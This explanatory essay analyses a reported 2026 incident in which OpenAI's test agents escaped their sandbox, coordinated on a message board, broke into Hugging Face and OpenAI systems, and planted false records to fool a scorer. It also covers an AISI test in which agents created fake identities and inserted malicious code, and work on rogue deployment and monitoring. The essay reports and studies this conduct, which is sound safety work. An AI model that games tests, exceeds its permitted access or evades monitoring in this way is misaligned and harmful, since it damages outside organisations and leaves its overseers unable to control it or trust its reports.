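OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its models from doing dangerous hacking, because it wanted to find out the most they could do. It had also made the models less likely to refuse. Other safeguards were missing because OpenAI had never extended them to all its internal tests. These included the standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain the models its customers use, and a monitoring system that looks for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. When OpenAI later ran the current version of that system on records of the incident, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging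 Face. It also found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make them over a hundred times less likely to attack computer systems during the test.

A reduction like that is especially valuable when so many agents are running, because it takes only one of them to start a message board. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 agents each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of starting one. The chance that at least one does is about 86%. If each agent becomes a hundred times less likely to start one, the chance that any of them does falls to about 2%.

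The takeover writers assumed cautious developers. OpenAI was cautious enough to confine its agents to a sandbox, but it didn't closely monitor what they did there. In late May, during earlier training runs, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who repaired a related breakdown in early July didn't realise what the agents had been doing. Their repair happened to erase the board, and the hacking tests resumed. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, after other agents had spent six days working their way into OpenAI's own network.

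### What were the agents after?

Wijk and colleagues used an AI to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave, in their written reasoning, for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason. The investigators didn't have time to check the results in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
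| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| A general look around for opportunities | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents that sought computers or credentials behaved much as Omohundro predicted. OpenAI also noticed that some agents stopped focusing on their own tasks and began to collect whatever might be useful to the group, though the group's purpose was still to pass a test.

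In another respect the agents behaved differently from Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off. Many volunteered for experiments that could crash them or make them fail their own task, so that the others could learn something. When one agent was reluctant to give up its remaining time, another argued that the reluctant agent had already spoiled its own chances and that the result could save hundreds. The reluctant agent agreed, which it wouldn't have done if it cared above all about its own survival, or even its own score.

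This cooperation also bears on Bostrom's argument that a single AI would find it easier to seize power than a group of conspirators, who have to fear one another. Here several hundred agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart shared their discoveries freely, and the investigators didn't notice any of them trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. But the agents weren't a single mind. They overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to wait, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

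The agents directed most of their deceit at machines. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, which the agents had planted to see if they could fool the scorer. All those that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The agents often thought about how to get past automatic security checks, but rarely about how to deceive people. One of the clearest exceptions was an agent that submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project and labelled it as a diagnostic. But there was so much text that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of it, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

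Many of the agents knew that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. One agent asked the others whether it could send the owner of a private dataset a polite email requesting access. Another vetoed the idea as manipulative, even though these agents were willing to break into a company. In Yudkowsky's story, by contrast, getting help from a stranger online is the easy first step.

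None of this looks much like a treacherous turn. An AI waiting for a chance to take power would avoid attention, but these agents left tens of thousands of messages, and earlier ones had overloaded a system so badly that it stopped working. OpenAI says this kind of cheating had already been increasing during training. It also describes no attempt by the agents to keep running elsewhere after the test. This is only mildly reassuring, because a patient and competent AI would be much less likely to appear in such a record. Still, the agents' clumsiness is what one would expect if AIs become good at deceit gradually.

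### A similar test, four days later

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, agents began to misbehave in a test at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates AI models. This time the agents were barely confined. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled.

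Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which records 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. The actions targeted real people and organisations but failed, and the institute knows of no harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the agents tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for two of the actions. Axios also reports that agents have escaped from closed environments during Anthropic's and Meta's own tests.

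Fake identities are closer to the early takeover scenarios than most of what happened at Hugging Face, because they can deceive people as well as software. The institute had also given its agents internet access, which OpenAI's agents had to break out to get. As with the invoices, the agents used what they had been given to try to get something no one had granted them.

### Could an AI live on its own?

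In 2024, METR analysed whether AIs could live and earn money independently of people. Such an AI would have to pay for its computers or steal the use of them. The losses in Andon Labs' trial suggest that paying was still difficult in late 2026, especially for an AI in hiding, which presumably wouldn't have a legal bank account or starting capital. ROME and the agents at OpenAI had more success with stealing, though only for a while, and as far as their developers report, none of them used the stolen computing power to live independently.

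An AI inside a company wouldn't need an income, because the company already pays for the computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of agents running inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI without the company's permission, which it calls a "rogue deployment".

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains why an agent might start one. Training rewards agents for convincing people, by whatever means, that they have solved a problem. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", often in elaborate ways that people wouldn't have thought of. An agent like this could seek more computing power just to finish a difficult task, without aiming to rule the world. The agents at OpenAI later pooled their computing power for much the same reason.

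### Bad security or a warning?

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the July incident a "major security failure" that OpenAI had turned into a publicity opportunity. In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he compared the models to genies that grant wishes in ways nobody wanted. OpenAI wanted a high score on a test, and stealing the answers was one way to get it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds only the attacker's speed and autonomy new, and recommends familiar precautions, such as isolating the machines that run code and limiting what each password can unlock.

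The sceptics are right that ordinary precautions would have helped a lot. OpenAI had told the models to hack, removed the filters that would have stopped them, and left its best monitoring system off. The models' behaviour shouldn't be taken as typical of a model helping a customer with a spreadsheet. But poor security doesn't explain why the agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. ROME's behaviour is also hard to explain this way, since its developers hadn't asked it to hack anything.

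Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognised the difference between stealing answers and solving the problem, and went ahead anyway. This doesn't support Schneier's explanation, written more than three weeks before the findings were published, that the model had stolen answers because it "didn't understand the difference". Schneier also suggested that the next prompt could rule out stolen answers, though he expected a clever genie to find another loophole. The instructions already told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used any other method. The agents responded by trying to hide what they had done.

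The early writers never thought that an AI needed to be hostile to be dangerous, though some people take comfort from the absence of bad intentions. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", but he was talking about OpenAI, not its models. Nothing on record suggests that the models wished Hugging Face any harm.

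OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said its models were reaching a level at which a real loss of control was possible. In September, Fortune (2026) reported warnings from Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. Marks pointed out that models from several developers had hacked their way into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this", and said researchers could only nudge AIs towards better behaviour. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." In his view, companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, the kind of pressure Sotala described.

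In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could ever be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

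These accounts are hard to weigh. Two dozen people are a small part of two large companies, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. A model that is hard to control during a test may be seeking lasting power, or it may be cheating on a task, as the agents in July were. But these employees have seen models that nobody outside the companies has been able to examine, and their fears fit what OpenAI and the British institute had already disclosed.

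Mills reports that staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Customers then couldn't give the models money and passwords, but the companies would still give them computing power and access to code. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The July incident supports that view, since about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a model that OpenAI had never planned to release.
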